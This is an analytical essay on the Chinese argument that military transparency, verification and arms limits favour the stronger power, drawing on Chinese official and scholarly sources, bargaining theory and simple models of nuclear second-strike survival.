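# The argument that military transparency and verification favor the stronger power

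## What is the argument, and what background does it need?

Chinese officials, military officers and scholars have long argued that military transparency and verification favor the stronger power. Transparency means that a state discloses its forces, budgets, plans or activities, either voluntarily or by agreement. Verification means checking that a state's declarations are true or that it is keeping an agreement. The United States and its allies generally present both as good for everyone involved. The Chinese reply is that the benefit depends on a state's relative strength. A state with a large force loses little by showing it and may deter rivals, while a state with a small force reveals by doing the same how little its opponent would have to destroy. Beijing Review (2012), an official Chinese weekly, made this point in nearly the same terms. The argument also covers arms limits that may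 freeze the stronger side's advantage and safety rules that may make it easier for the stronger side's ships and aircraft to operate near the weaker side's territory.

### Three claims

The exposure claim is that disclosure and inspection show a stronger opponent where the weaker side is vulnerable. China, for example, keeps part of its nuclear force on mobile launchers. To destroy them in a surprise attack, an opponent would need to know how many there are, where they are based and where they go when they leave. A declaration listing the bases would supply some of that information, and inspectors touring the garrisons might learn more.

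The lock-in claim is that verified limits preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed tomorrow to stop at their present numbers of usable nuclear warheads. The United States would keep about six for every one of China's, and inspectors would be there to make sure that China never closed the gap. China's traditional answer has been that it will not enter arms control with the United States or Russia until both make deep cuts. President Trump gave a version of the exchange in November 2026, which the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records: when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. (President Xi's statement before that month's three-way summit with Trump and Putin left the old precondition out, though the summit produced no steps toward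 limits either.)

The safer-operations claim concerns military conduct more than weapons. The claim is that safety rules make the stronger side's operations near the weaker side's territory less risky, and so encourage them. US surveillance planes fly along the Chinese coast outside China's territorial sea. China calls these flights close-in reconnaissance and sends fighters to meet them. If both air forces agreed on a minimum distance and standard radio calls, a collision would become less likely. Each flight would then be less dangerous for the American crew and less politically risky for Washington, so on this reasoning Washington would order more flights.

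Chinese authors often make these claims together, but none of them depends on another. A hotline between two defense ministries reveals nothing about missile bases and doesn't limit forces, so only the safer-operations claim could apply to it. An honest defense white paper exposes a force without limiting it. A ban on nuclear test explosions, monitored by seismic stations around the world, could protect the lead of a country that has already tested a great deal, even if no foreign inspector ever entered a missile base. Showing that satellites have already found every Chinese silo would therefore answer part of the exposure claim but none of the lock-in claim.

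### The terms

China and the United States largely agree on what the terms mean. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). In their joint *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, the P5 (2022) agreed on definitions in all their languages, and China coordinated the work on the first edition. The glossary defines a "transparency measure" as a voluntary or agreed measure for providing information on plans, activities or capabilities in order to increase predictability, confidence, trust and security. The glossary has no legal force, but it narrows the disagreement. China accepts that disclosure is meant to have those effects but disputes whether it has them for a weaker country.

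On-site inspection is verification by foreign or international inspectors who visit the facility itself. Under the P5 definition, they get access only to specified facilities, on the terms of the agreement. Those terms vary a good deal. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes baseline inspections from challenge inspections. Baseline inspections check the first declared count of missiles and launchers at each base. Challenge inspections take place at very short notice when another party asks for them, and some treaties let the host refuse. Inspectors can also be stationed permanently at a factory's gates to check what goes in and out, normally without the right to go inside.

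How much an inspection reveals depends partly on its design. The P5 glossary defines an "information barrier" as equipment or procedures that let inspectors take the measurement they need while blocking unrelated secret information. For instance, an inspector might learn whether an object is a warhead but nothing about how the warhead works.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations, signals interception and other remote sensors, which it uses to watch others without their consent. Inspection differs mainly in requiring consent. Arms treaties usually combine the two. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, used nearly every tool available. UNIDIR's companion volume on verification, also titled *Coming to Terms with Security*, lists the treaty's tools as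 national technical means, data exchanges, restrictions on location, continuous monitoring at the gates of a production plant, and on-site inspections.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a rule of conduct, that lowers the risk of war by mistake without limiting weapons. Some glossaries, including the Middlebury Institute's, define the term more broadly to include transparency and verification. The narrower definition keeps the claim about safer operations separate from the claim about exposure.

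The last term is the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. The need for one explains why the exposure claim comes up so often in nuclear matters. A country with thousands of warheads can lose most of them and still retaliate, but one with a few hundred has to hide them, move them or bury them deep, and hiding works only as long as the other side does not know where they are. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, the Chinese arms control scholar Li (2015) describes the traditional view in Beijing that a small force is enough if it can survive, but that it needs more secrecy than a large one.

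### Why the United States wants these tools

American officials and governments in the region have pressed China for years to be more open about its military. According to *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders, 2010), a US National Defense University study, Chinese officials answer that their transparency has improved and that weaker countries should not be held to US standards.

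One American reason is that secrecy invites worst-case planning, because planners who cannot see the other side's forces tend to assume they are larger. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) review past US forecasts in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put China at 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's own estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Secrecy was not the only cause of these errors, since any ten- or twenty-year projection has to guess at decisions that leaders have not yet made, but a published Chinese total would have corrected the starting point. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe arms races as a cycle in which each country adds forces in response to what it thinks the other is adding, so an overestimate can lead a country to add forces even if the other side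 has not.

A second reason for transparency is to prevent accidents and misreadings. In a crisis, leaders have little time and poor information, and a routine exercise can look like preparation for an attack. Hotlines and advance notice are an easy way to guard against such mistakes. Also, according to a standard account of why wars start, two governments are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win, so hiding one's strength is dangerous for both. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro asks why Beijing would choose secrecy if it raises the risk of conflict.

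The title of Ola Dahlman's essay in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) gives the purposes of verification as detecting, deterring and building confidence. A government that expects inspectors to catch a violation has less reason to cheat, and its treaty partner has less reason to keep extra weapons in reserve.

### Who is the weaker side?

China is plainly the weaker power in nuclear weapons, but comparisons go wrong because people mix total inventories with usable stockpiles. The United States and Russia each hold more than 1,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which count toward their headline totals of more than 5,000 each but not toward their usable stockpiles. Breaking Defense (2025) gave totals of 5,177 for the United States and 5,459 for Russia, and TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),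 still put both above 5,000 in January 2026. The usable and deployed figures below are SIPRI's for that month, from The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* and from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

| | All warheads, including retired | Usable stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,177 (2025) | about 3,700 | over 1,700 |
| Russia | 5,459 (2025) | about 4,400 | over 1,700 |
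| China | about 620 | about 620 | perhaps up to 34 |

The last column is so lopsided because China stores the great majority of its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them.

The figure of 620 is uncertain, partly because China has never published a total. SIPRI's estimate matches the one in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, but Kristensen and Korda worked on both, so the match is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon's number is in the low 600s, and Kristensen and colleagues write that they can reproduce it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's newly built missile silos. They also warn that outside estimates tend to build on one another. Official data on the US and Russian arsenals has also become scarcer, because New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, ending the declarations that let outsiders count deployed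 forces. Among the other smaller nuclear powers, Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its numbers, and France did the same in March 2026.

This uncertainty is too small to change the ranking of nuclear stockpiles by size. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

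Which country is stronger depends on what is being compared. By January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda, China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads to put on them. China is also strong in conventional forces near its own coast. *Booby traps*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post written before China had tested its "carrier-killer" anti-ship missile, described a plan to use such missiles, submarines and cyber-warfare to deter a much larger opponent. China also built up its land-based medium- and intermediate-range missiles while the INF Treaty, which did not bind it, barred the United States from having any, until the treaty ended in 2019. The United States, however, leads in artificial intelligence. The argument therefore needs to specify what the "stronger power" is stronger at.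 A rule that would expose China's nuclear force might be less welcome to American commanders if it were applied to missiles around Taiwan.

### What would count as evidence

A test of the exposure claim should measure what disclosure adds to what an opponent's satellites and other sensors already collect. The clearest support would be a case in which a stronger state used information from a declaration or an inspection to plan or carry out an attack. Weaker support would be evidence that an opponent can't learn some particular item by other means, such as the real number of warheads or the patrol areas of mobile launchers, and that disclosing it would reduce the number of weapons that survived a first strike. Evidence against the claim would include weaker states that opened up and kept a working second-strike force, and inspections that settled the question of compliance and leaked little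 else. Kardon (2010), in *China’s Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, pointed out that the logic that made a weak China secretive should make a stronger China more open. If China catches up in some field and stays just as closed there, fear of exposure is probably not the whole reason.

The lock-in claim is harder to test because it requires comparing what happened under a treaty with what would have happened without it. A treaty would support the claim if the gap at signing lasted as long as the limits did, while the leader went on improving whatever the treaty left unrestricted. A treaty that cut the leader more than the follower would count against the claim, as would a follower that caught up while bound by the same rules. But a lasting gap is not enough. If a treaty holds the ratio at six to one, and the leader would otherwise have pushed it to ten to one, the limit has helped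 the weaker side. When a country proposes a ban soon after finishing its own program, the timing is some evidence of its motive, but the ban's effect on the gap still has to be shown separately.

The safer-operations claim can be tested by counting US flights and voyages near China before and after a rule took effect. A rise beyond the earlier trend would support the claim, particularly if American planners gave the lower risk as a reason. Flat numbers would weigh against it, as would an increase that began years before the rule or that tracked something else, such as the growth of the Chinese navy. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the rule left China worse off. A midair collision can kill the Chinese pilot as easily as the American one, so the rule could make China safer even if it brought more American planes to the coast.

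## Who in China makes the argument, and on what grounds?

The argument appeared in print in China well before the texts foreign specialists now quote most often. Kardon found it in China Daily in October 2007, which described low transparency as a way for weaker states to protect themselves. In the same day's paper, Major General Luo Yuan of the Academy of Military Sciences, the armed forces' leading research institute, said the right degree of openness depends on the international situation. Two years later Lu Yin, a researcher at the military's National Defense University, said transparency favors the strong, who can use it to pressure or even bully the weak.

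The fuller versions of the argument date from 2012 to 2020 and come from a foreign ministry official, a committee of military scholars and three individual writers. They all argue that openness favors the stronger power, but they give different reasons, some of which are in tension.

### How secrecy protects a weak state

Teng Jianqun, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the foreign ministry, wrote the Beijing Review article that put the exposure claim so plainly. Teng (2012), in *Strategic Transparency*, argued that publishing the details of a minimal nuclear arsenal would "undoubtedly invalidate" it as a deterrent. One reason is that an opponent who knows what a weak country has will find it easier to destroy. The other comes from a story in the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which the statesman Zhuge Liang has almost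 nobody to defend his fortress against a formidable army, so he makes the enemy suspect that it is full of traps.

The first mechanism is mainly a reason to hide locations, because a mobile missile that an opponent can't find will survive even if the opponent knows exactly how many there are. Zhuge Liang's trick is a reason to hide numbers, and it works only while the enemy thinks there may be more soldiers than there are.

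Chinese officers and officials who defend secrecy about numbers mostly argue that uncertainty helps deter opponents. In December 2013 the Academy of Military Sciences published the third edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that 35 scholars wrote for Chinese officers. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, translated its main nuclear passages for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The textbook recommends "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" on the grounds that if opponents have to guess how strong China's nuclear force is, and when and on what scale it would strike back, their decisions become harder and a limited force deters them better.

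Seven years later Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, used almost the same words in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020). His reasons for keeping numbers ambiguous were specific to the United States. By his count it had about 6,000 warheads, and it refused to promise not to use them first. It was building missile defenses, which might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American attack. It had also left the INF Treaty and was talking about placing intermediate-range missiles near China, where Fu said they would threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces.

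Fu apparently wanted American planners to stay uncertain about China's arsenal and everyone else to think of it as small. He would not confirm any figure, but when the interviewer raised an American envoy's suggestion that China might already have 1,000 warheads, he pointed to the Pentagon's estimate in the low 200s. A bluff like Zhuge Liang's would have meant leaving the higher number unchallenged. Fu also used the Pentagon's estimate to argue that China belongs with Britain and France, not with the United States and Russia.

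### Intentions before numbers

Several of these writers also say that foreigners ask for the wrong information. Lu (2012), in the Berlin conference paper *Military Transparency involving China and the United States*, ranked transparency about strategic intentions above transparency about capabilities. Teng applies this to nuclear weapons, arguing that their number and location matter little because China has pledged since its first test in 1964 never to use them first. Fu called China the most transparent of the nuclear powers on doctrine, and said nobody could expect it to be transparent on numbers too.

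The preference for intentions is a rival explanation for Chinese secrecy, because a government that held it sincerely would have the same reason to withhold numbers after it became strong. But a pledge is easy to make, and foreign governments can't verify it from its text. Some of the best evidence that China means its pledge is that it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would slow a surprise attack, though that is itself information about capabilities. Teng's position is also awkward, because if the numbers matter so little, it is hard to see why publishing them would ruin the deterrent.

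The doctrine is also less open than Fu suggested. The textbook recommends making opponents guess at the timing and scale of retaliation, which are matters of doctrine. It also says that China could launch its missiles after confirming an enemy nuclear launch but before any warhead had landed, and that this would be consistent with the pledge. Kulacki notes that it doesn't explain how China would confirm the launch, which a foreign planner would want to know.

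Lu and Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow at a center of the Academy of Military Sciences, argue that trust should come before disclosure. In *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, Zhou (2013) compared disclosure to a confession, which people don't make to possible enemies. China Daily ran the essay a few days later as *Military transparency comes with trust*. Lu defends this order with Cold War history. Talks on confidence-building measures in Europe began in the 1970s and led in stages to information exchanges and inspections, up to the Vienna Document of 1992.

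But by Lu's own account, the two blocs negotiated because they mistrusted each other and feared misjudgment, and the measures helped prevent accidental conflict. This history fits the American view better than Lu's, since it shows adversaries using transparency before they trusted each other.

Lu and Teng also appeal to history and culture. Lu writes that a century of foreign invasion and colonial rule left China instinctively protective of its security. Teng cites Sun Tzu on deception and Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile. Memories of invasion may well explain why the argument appeals to Chinese readers. But if culture rather than weakness were the main cause of China's secrecy, China would stay secretive however strong it became. Zhou, who remarks that culture can be cultivated, expected China to open up as it grew more confident in its own strength and in others' good intentions.

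### Arms control as a struggle

The textbook states the lock-in claim most clearly. It accepts that nuclear arms control lowers the risk of war and saves money, and calls it a trend that China should support. But it says that nuclear powers, especially the largest, also use arms control to protect their own superiority and to limit or weaken their rivals' forces. It describes the whole process as a struggle. The original word, printed under the English in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), is *douzheng*, a stock term in Communist Party writing that covers political contests as well as fights.

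The authors also point out that a limit affects a small force more noticeably than a large one. They advise China not to act hastily while conditions are unripe or while it is unsure of the other side's motives. Meanwhile, it should develop its forces so that it has the initiative in later negotiations. Kulacki finds it paradoxical to prepare for arms control by building weapons, but the advice follows directly from the lock-in claim. If a treaty preserves the ratio that exists on the day of signing, the weaker side should build up its forces before it signs.

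Zhou's point about "strategic equilibrium" is narrower. He writes that Washington and Moscow could negotiate reductions only because each thought it had more than enough warheads and could give up the excess without upsetting the balance between them. China, he argues, has no such equilibrium with the United States. His concern is that China lacks the margin that made cuts safe for the other two, not that limits would preserve an American lead. An agreement that required no Chinese cuts would therefore answer much of his objection. It would not answer the textbook's, because a cap can preserve the American lead even if China gives up no warheads.

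Fu came close to making the lock-in claim. He saw no "fair and equitable basis" for joining American and Russian negotiations while the arsenals were so unequal. He said China would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to a comparable level, but he did not expect that in his lifetime. He also called the invitation to join a ploy to give Washington a pretext for abandoning New START.

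Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy who pressed the invitation, had done little to calm such suspicions. He had boasted the year before that Washington could win an arms race by outspending its rival "into oblivion" (Hiim and Trøan, 2021). *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) reviews a decade of Chinese assessments and finds that many strategists regard American proposals as a trap to lock in nuclear superiority and win the moral high ground. Hiim and Trøan judge this skepticism overly cynical but not baseless, because American officials had offered few specific proposals that would serve Chinese interests.

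China supports the nuclear test ban and a proposed treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*. Chinese officials apply the lock-in claim mainly to limits on the size of the country's arsenal.

### Whose view is it?

The five texts differ in standing as well as in content.

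| Text | Standing | Exposure claim | Lock-in claim | Safer-operations claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng, March 2012 | Individual scholar | Yes | No | No |
| Lu, June 2012 | Individual officer | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou, July 2013 | Individual military scholar | Briefly | In part | No |
| *The Science of Military Strategy*, December 2013 (nuclear passages) | Military textbook | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fu, October 2020 | Official position | Yes | In part | No |

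None of them makes the safer-operations claim. Lu praises the defense hotlines that China had set up with Russia and the United States since 2008, saying they reduce miscalculation. An author can evidently believe that stronger countries use transparency to contain weaker ones and still welcome a measure that makes accidents less likely.

Only Fu was speaking for the government, and the ministry published the transcript itself. The government's white papers, including the 2025 one on arms control, are more authoritative than an interview, but an interviewer can press for answers that a white paper leaves out. Kulacki considers the textbook more candid than white papers, editorials or journal articles because a committee wrote it to educate Chinese officers, not for a diplomatic purpose. It is good evidence of what the military teaches its officers, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders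 have decided. The academy also published it openly, so the committee could expect foreign specialists to read it.

Teng was writing in an English-language weekly and Lu was speaking at a German conference. Both were addressing foreigners, so both had reason to make the policy sound as reasonable as possible. Lu called the conference paper one Chinese officer's perception.

Other Chinese specialists are more favorable to openness. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University, writing in a journal that the foreign ministry supervises, argues that the American-Soviet negotiations show how regular dialogue and transparency about military modernization can build confidence and prevent miscalculation. Tong Zhao (2020), a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who used to work in Beijing, argued that arms control could help China head off threats to its security. But specialists on either side may have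 little influence. Zhao describes China's arms control experts as scattered and without a strong voice, and says that talks will gain momentum only if the top leaders support them. If so, we could learn little about Xi Jinping's views even from a complete survey of the experts.

### Mastro's study

The broadest attempt to explain the pattern is *The Vulnerability of Rising Powers*, which Mastro published in the journal Asian Security in 2016. Mastro has also worked on China strategy as a US Air Force reservist, so she is hardly a spokesperson for Beijing. Her "vulnerability hypothesis" explains why rising powers are likely to reject military transparency and under what conditions they might change their minds. Mastro evaluated more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and identified four threads of thinking that fit the hypothesis:

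- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a declining hegemon.
- Transparency raises the risk of war while power is shifting from one state to another.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages.
- Only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The last two threads make up the exposure claim. The first of these is a judgment about American motives, which matters because exposure is dangerous only if the stronger side might attack. The other contradicts the usual American view that openness prevents wars. The reasoning is presumably that if a leading power can see exactly how fast a rival is growing, it may start a preventive war while it is still ahead. Whether that follows depends on assumptions that formal models of war spell out. None of the four threads is about treaties freezing a lead or safety rules encouraging patrols, so of the three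 claims, the study supports only the exposure claim as a description of Chinese thinking.

Mastro selected her sources for their authority. In research on the Chinese military, an authoritative text is normally one backed by an institution, such as a ministry, a party newspaper or a military academy, so that it reflects more than its writer's opinion. By that standard, the textbook and Fu's interview would count for much more than Teng's essay. But institutions approve texts for a purpose, and writers repeat approved lines, so even a hundred texts that draw on the same line are not independent evidence.

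This method can show that the argument is widespread in serious Chinese writing and what reasons writers give for it. It can't show that leaders privately believe the argument, because a government using weakness as an excuse would allow much the same passages into print. It also can't show that the belief causes the secrecy, which might instead come from habit or a wish to hide new weapons.

### A reason or a pretext?

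Critics suspect that China uses its claims of vulnerability as an excuse to hide a buildup, and Fu's interview is their best evidence. Fu acknowledged that China was modernizing its nuclear forces but promised that its policy of minimum deterrence would not change. He said China had the money and technology to expand but chose not to, and he dismissed a Chinese journalist's call for 1,000 warheads as one man's opinion.

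At the time, the Pentagon expected the stockpile to at least double within a decade, according to Lo's *American hostility means China can’t come clean on its nuclear arsenal*. It reached the low 600s in only about four years, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, which also says that China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 is now higher than the journalist's number.

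Fu's assurance was thus a poor guide to what followed, but this doesn't show that the case for ambiguity was insincere. The academy had made the same case to Chinese officers in 2013, in a book that also explicitly advised a buildup. Secrecy could both protect a small force and hide its growth from rivals who might respond. The lock-in claim makes it even harder to tell sincerity from pretext, because a government that believed the claim would expand before negotiating, and so would one that used it only as an excuse.

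The best evidence of whether China's stated reason for secrecy was sincere would be internal records of leaders discussing what to disclose. The reason was sincere if they worried about losing missiles in a first strike, but at least partly a pretext if they worried mainly about alarming Washington or China's neighbors. No such records are public, and the textbook is the nearest substitute.

Fear of attack is a good reason to hide bases, patrol routes and perhaps warhead numbers, but a poor reason to hide budget details, since knowing what the navy spends on research doesn't help anyone find a missile launcher. The more information of that sort China withholds, the less of its secrecy can be explained by fear of attack.

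Fu said that China would insist on discussing missile defense in any bilateral dialogue. If Washington offered real limits on missile defense and Beijing still refused to discuss numbers, the critics' case would be much stronger. Hiim and Trøan point to a lack of specific American offers, which means that nobody had properly tried this by 2021.

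## When does disclosure harm the weaker side?

Even if Chinese leaders were using the argument as an excuse, it could still be correct. Political scientists have studied most parts of the argument, often with other countries in mind, and their work helps distinguish disclosures that endanger a weak state from those that protect it.

### Why governments hide their strength

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how secrecy can lead to war. War is costly, so two governments that agreed on its likely outcome could settle for roughly that outcome and save the cost. Suppose they are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better than war. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

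The governments could end such a disagreement by comparing what they know, but each also wants a good bargain. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide what it has because showing it would invite attack or spoil a surprise. Claims alone therefore prove little, since weak and strong governments have the same reason to boast. To be convincing, a government has to do something costly that a weaker one would avoid, such as building weapons or mobilizing troops.

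Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better informed because Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. The Tsar refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, believing that Japan would not dare to fight. Japan couldn't correct this belief, because Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts. Explaining the war plan might have shown enough strength to win Japan a settlement, but it might also have ruined the plan.

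Japan's secret was valuable mainly because Japan intended to strike first. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so its most valuable secret is the location of the weapons that would have to survive an attack. Fearon also admitted that nobody had worked out the theory of hiding capabilities. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

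Disclosure can also make war more likely, by Fearon's own reasoning about first strikes. Let p₁ be the stronger side's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p₂ its chance if the other side does. When nobody can enforce a settlement, peace is stable only if p₁ − p₂ is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the prize. In the $100 example those costs come to 0.4. Telling the stronger side where the targets are raises p₁. Nuclear retaliation would make the costs enormous, but only if some of the weaker side's weapons survive the attack.

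### Twenty launchers

Keeping locations secret can matter a great deal to a small force. Suppose a country has 20 missile launchers, and its opponent fires one warhead at each launcher it has located, with a 90 percent chance of destroying it. If the opponent has located all 20, two survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 12 percent (0.9 to the 20th power). If four stay hidden, those four survive along with a tenth of the other 16, for an average of 5.6. A country with 400 launchers, all located, keeps about 40.

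The opponent can improve its odds by aiming two warheads at each launcher. If the warheads fail independently, a located launcher survives only one time in a hundred.

| | Average survivors, one warhead each | Chance that none survives | Average survivors, two warheads each | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers, all located | 2 | 12% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 launchers, 4 hidden | 5.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
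| 400 launchers, all located | 40 | practically 0 | 4 | 2% |

If an attacker aims two warheads at each launcher it can locate, a country that hides four launchers keeps about as many as one that has 400 in the open. A country with 400 launchers could therefore publish a map of them and still expect to retaliate. A country with 20 that did the same would lose most of the launchers it could otherwise have counted on. The claim that disclosure exposes the weaker side is right about launcher locations.

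Missile defenses make hiding even more important. Suppose interceptors stop half of the missiles that survive. If the opponent has located all 20 launchers and aims one warhead at each, the chance that no missile gets through rises from 12 to 36 percent. If four of the launchers are hidden, the chance is about 3 percent.

All these odds are for shots that succeed or fail independently. If they all succeeded or failed together, perhaps depending on whether the launchers had enough warning to scatter, two of the 20 launchers would still survive on average, but nine times out of ten none would.

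Publishing an honest total hurts a country when its opponent has already found nearly everything, because the opponent learns that it can stop searching. Say the opponent has located 16 launchers and thinks it equally likely that there are no others or that there are four more. Its chance of destroying everything is about 18.5 percent if there are only 16 and zero if there are 20, so it puts its overall chance at about 9 percent. If the country admits to having 16, that estimate doubles. If the country convinces the opponent that it has 20, the estimate falls to zero. A country with 16 therefore gains from the opponent's doubt, as in Teng's story of the undefended fortress.

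It is hard for a country with 20 launchers to convince its opponent that it has them, because a country with 16 would also like to claim 20. Opening its bases would prove the number but also reveal the launchers' locations. It could instead drive all 20 through the capital on one day and send them back into hiding. If none were dummies, that would prove the total without showing where the launchers would be in a war.

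### How much uncertainty is enough?

For decades China relied on its opponents' doubt about whether they had found everything. Wu Riqiang (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, uses the term "first strike uncertainty" for the probability that an attacker would suffer nuclear retaliation. The usual Western standard, assured retaliation, requires a second-strike force even after a surprise attack in peacetime. Wu lists four ways to get there:

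- building a very large number of weapons
- keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times
- keeping missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack
- keeping mobile launchers constantly and randomly on the move

By Wu's account, China did none of these in 2013. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and it kept its mobile launchers in garrisons or tunnels in peacetime, with most warheads stored elsewhere. Each launch unit traveled with several service trucks, which made it easier to spot. It could fire only from sites that surveyors had prepared. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modeled a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's retaliation "far from assured" in every case.

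To find out how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, Wu looked for the point at which foreign governments began to believe that China could strike back. The Soviet Union still made nuclear threats during the border crisis of 1969, five years after China's first test, so the uncertainty was evidently too low then. By the mid-1970s China had about 25 DF-3 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometers. The missiles used liquid fuel and took four hours to prepare for launch, but American and Soviet leaders concluded that they could not destroy all of the missiles in a first strike. Wu infers that a few mobile, concealed missiles that can reach the opponent are enough.

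China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s, when their missile troops had learned to launch without outside technicians. Wu attributes the ten-year gap to how intelligence agencies work. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

This evidence concerns beliefs, and nobody tested whether 25 missiles would have stopped a government determined to attack. A superpower with no wish to attack China would have behaved the same way as one that was deterred. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China. Wu replies that they unreasonably assumed perfect intelligence. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, with no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But Wu warns against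 applying this result to China, because American intelligence watches China's missiles much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's.

The United States and the Soviet Union had arsenals large enough to withstand disclosure. Their arms treaties required them to exchange the numbers, coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic forces.

### Can inspectors check without exposing?

The launcher calculation leaves out what a country might get in return for disclosure, which in a treaty would be the other side's restraint. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* when that exchange is good enough for both sides.

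The model has one state that might arm and another that wants to stop it. In each round the arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The monitoring state sometimes detects the investment, more often if its monitors are inside the country. It can then end the deal and either attack or build up its own forces.

A deal has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, which means that cheating must not pay. In simplified notation:

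δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance per round that the monitoring state detects a secret investment that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance per round that the investment succeeds, and k is its cost. G is what the arming state gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and war, and so the most a cheater can lose. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because future gains count for a little less. If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and δ is 0.99, a state with a 10 percent chance of success per round must be watched closely enough that τ is about 22 percent. If its chance of success doubles to 20 percent, τ must be about 62 percent.

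A deal must also meet the security requirement. Monitors may learn things that would help in a war, and if they learn enough, the monitoring state will do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no treaty can satisfy both sides.

If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in this model, however fast the arming state could build. That weakens the argument in Mastro's Chinese sources that openness is dangerous while power is shifting. Under a well-monitored treaty, the leader can respond as soon as its rival breaks the limits, so it need not attack early. Openness without a treaty does not protect the rival in this way, and Coe and Vaynman show that a state with no deal stays closed. Washington had made China few specific offers, so the model would predict Beijing's refusal to open up,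 whatever its leaders' motives.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what is banned. A ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, would take inspectors to a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons could take them to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. The trade-off also depends on what else a country hides. Where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites, inspectors learn little that is not already public. In a closed state with military-run factories, they may learn about corruption, dissent or unrelated weapons. Any given inspection is therefore riskier for China because it is generally secretive.

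The model does not require the monitored state to be the weaker one. The claim that disclosure harms the weaker side more rests on the launcher calculation, which shows that the same information about locations hurts a small force far more than a large one. Strong states have feared inspectors too. In the 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections that might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material.

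### The historical record

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal violations. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could turn to war work quickly and only intrusive inspections would have caught cheating. British ministers refused such inspections mainly because they feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. They were protecting a bluff about British strength more than hiding targets from a French attack.

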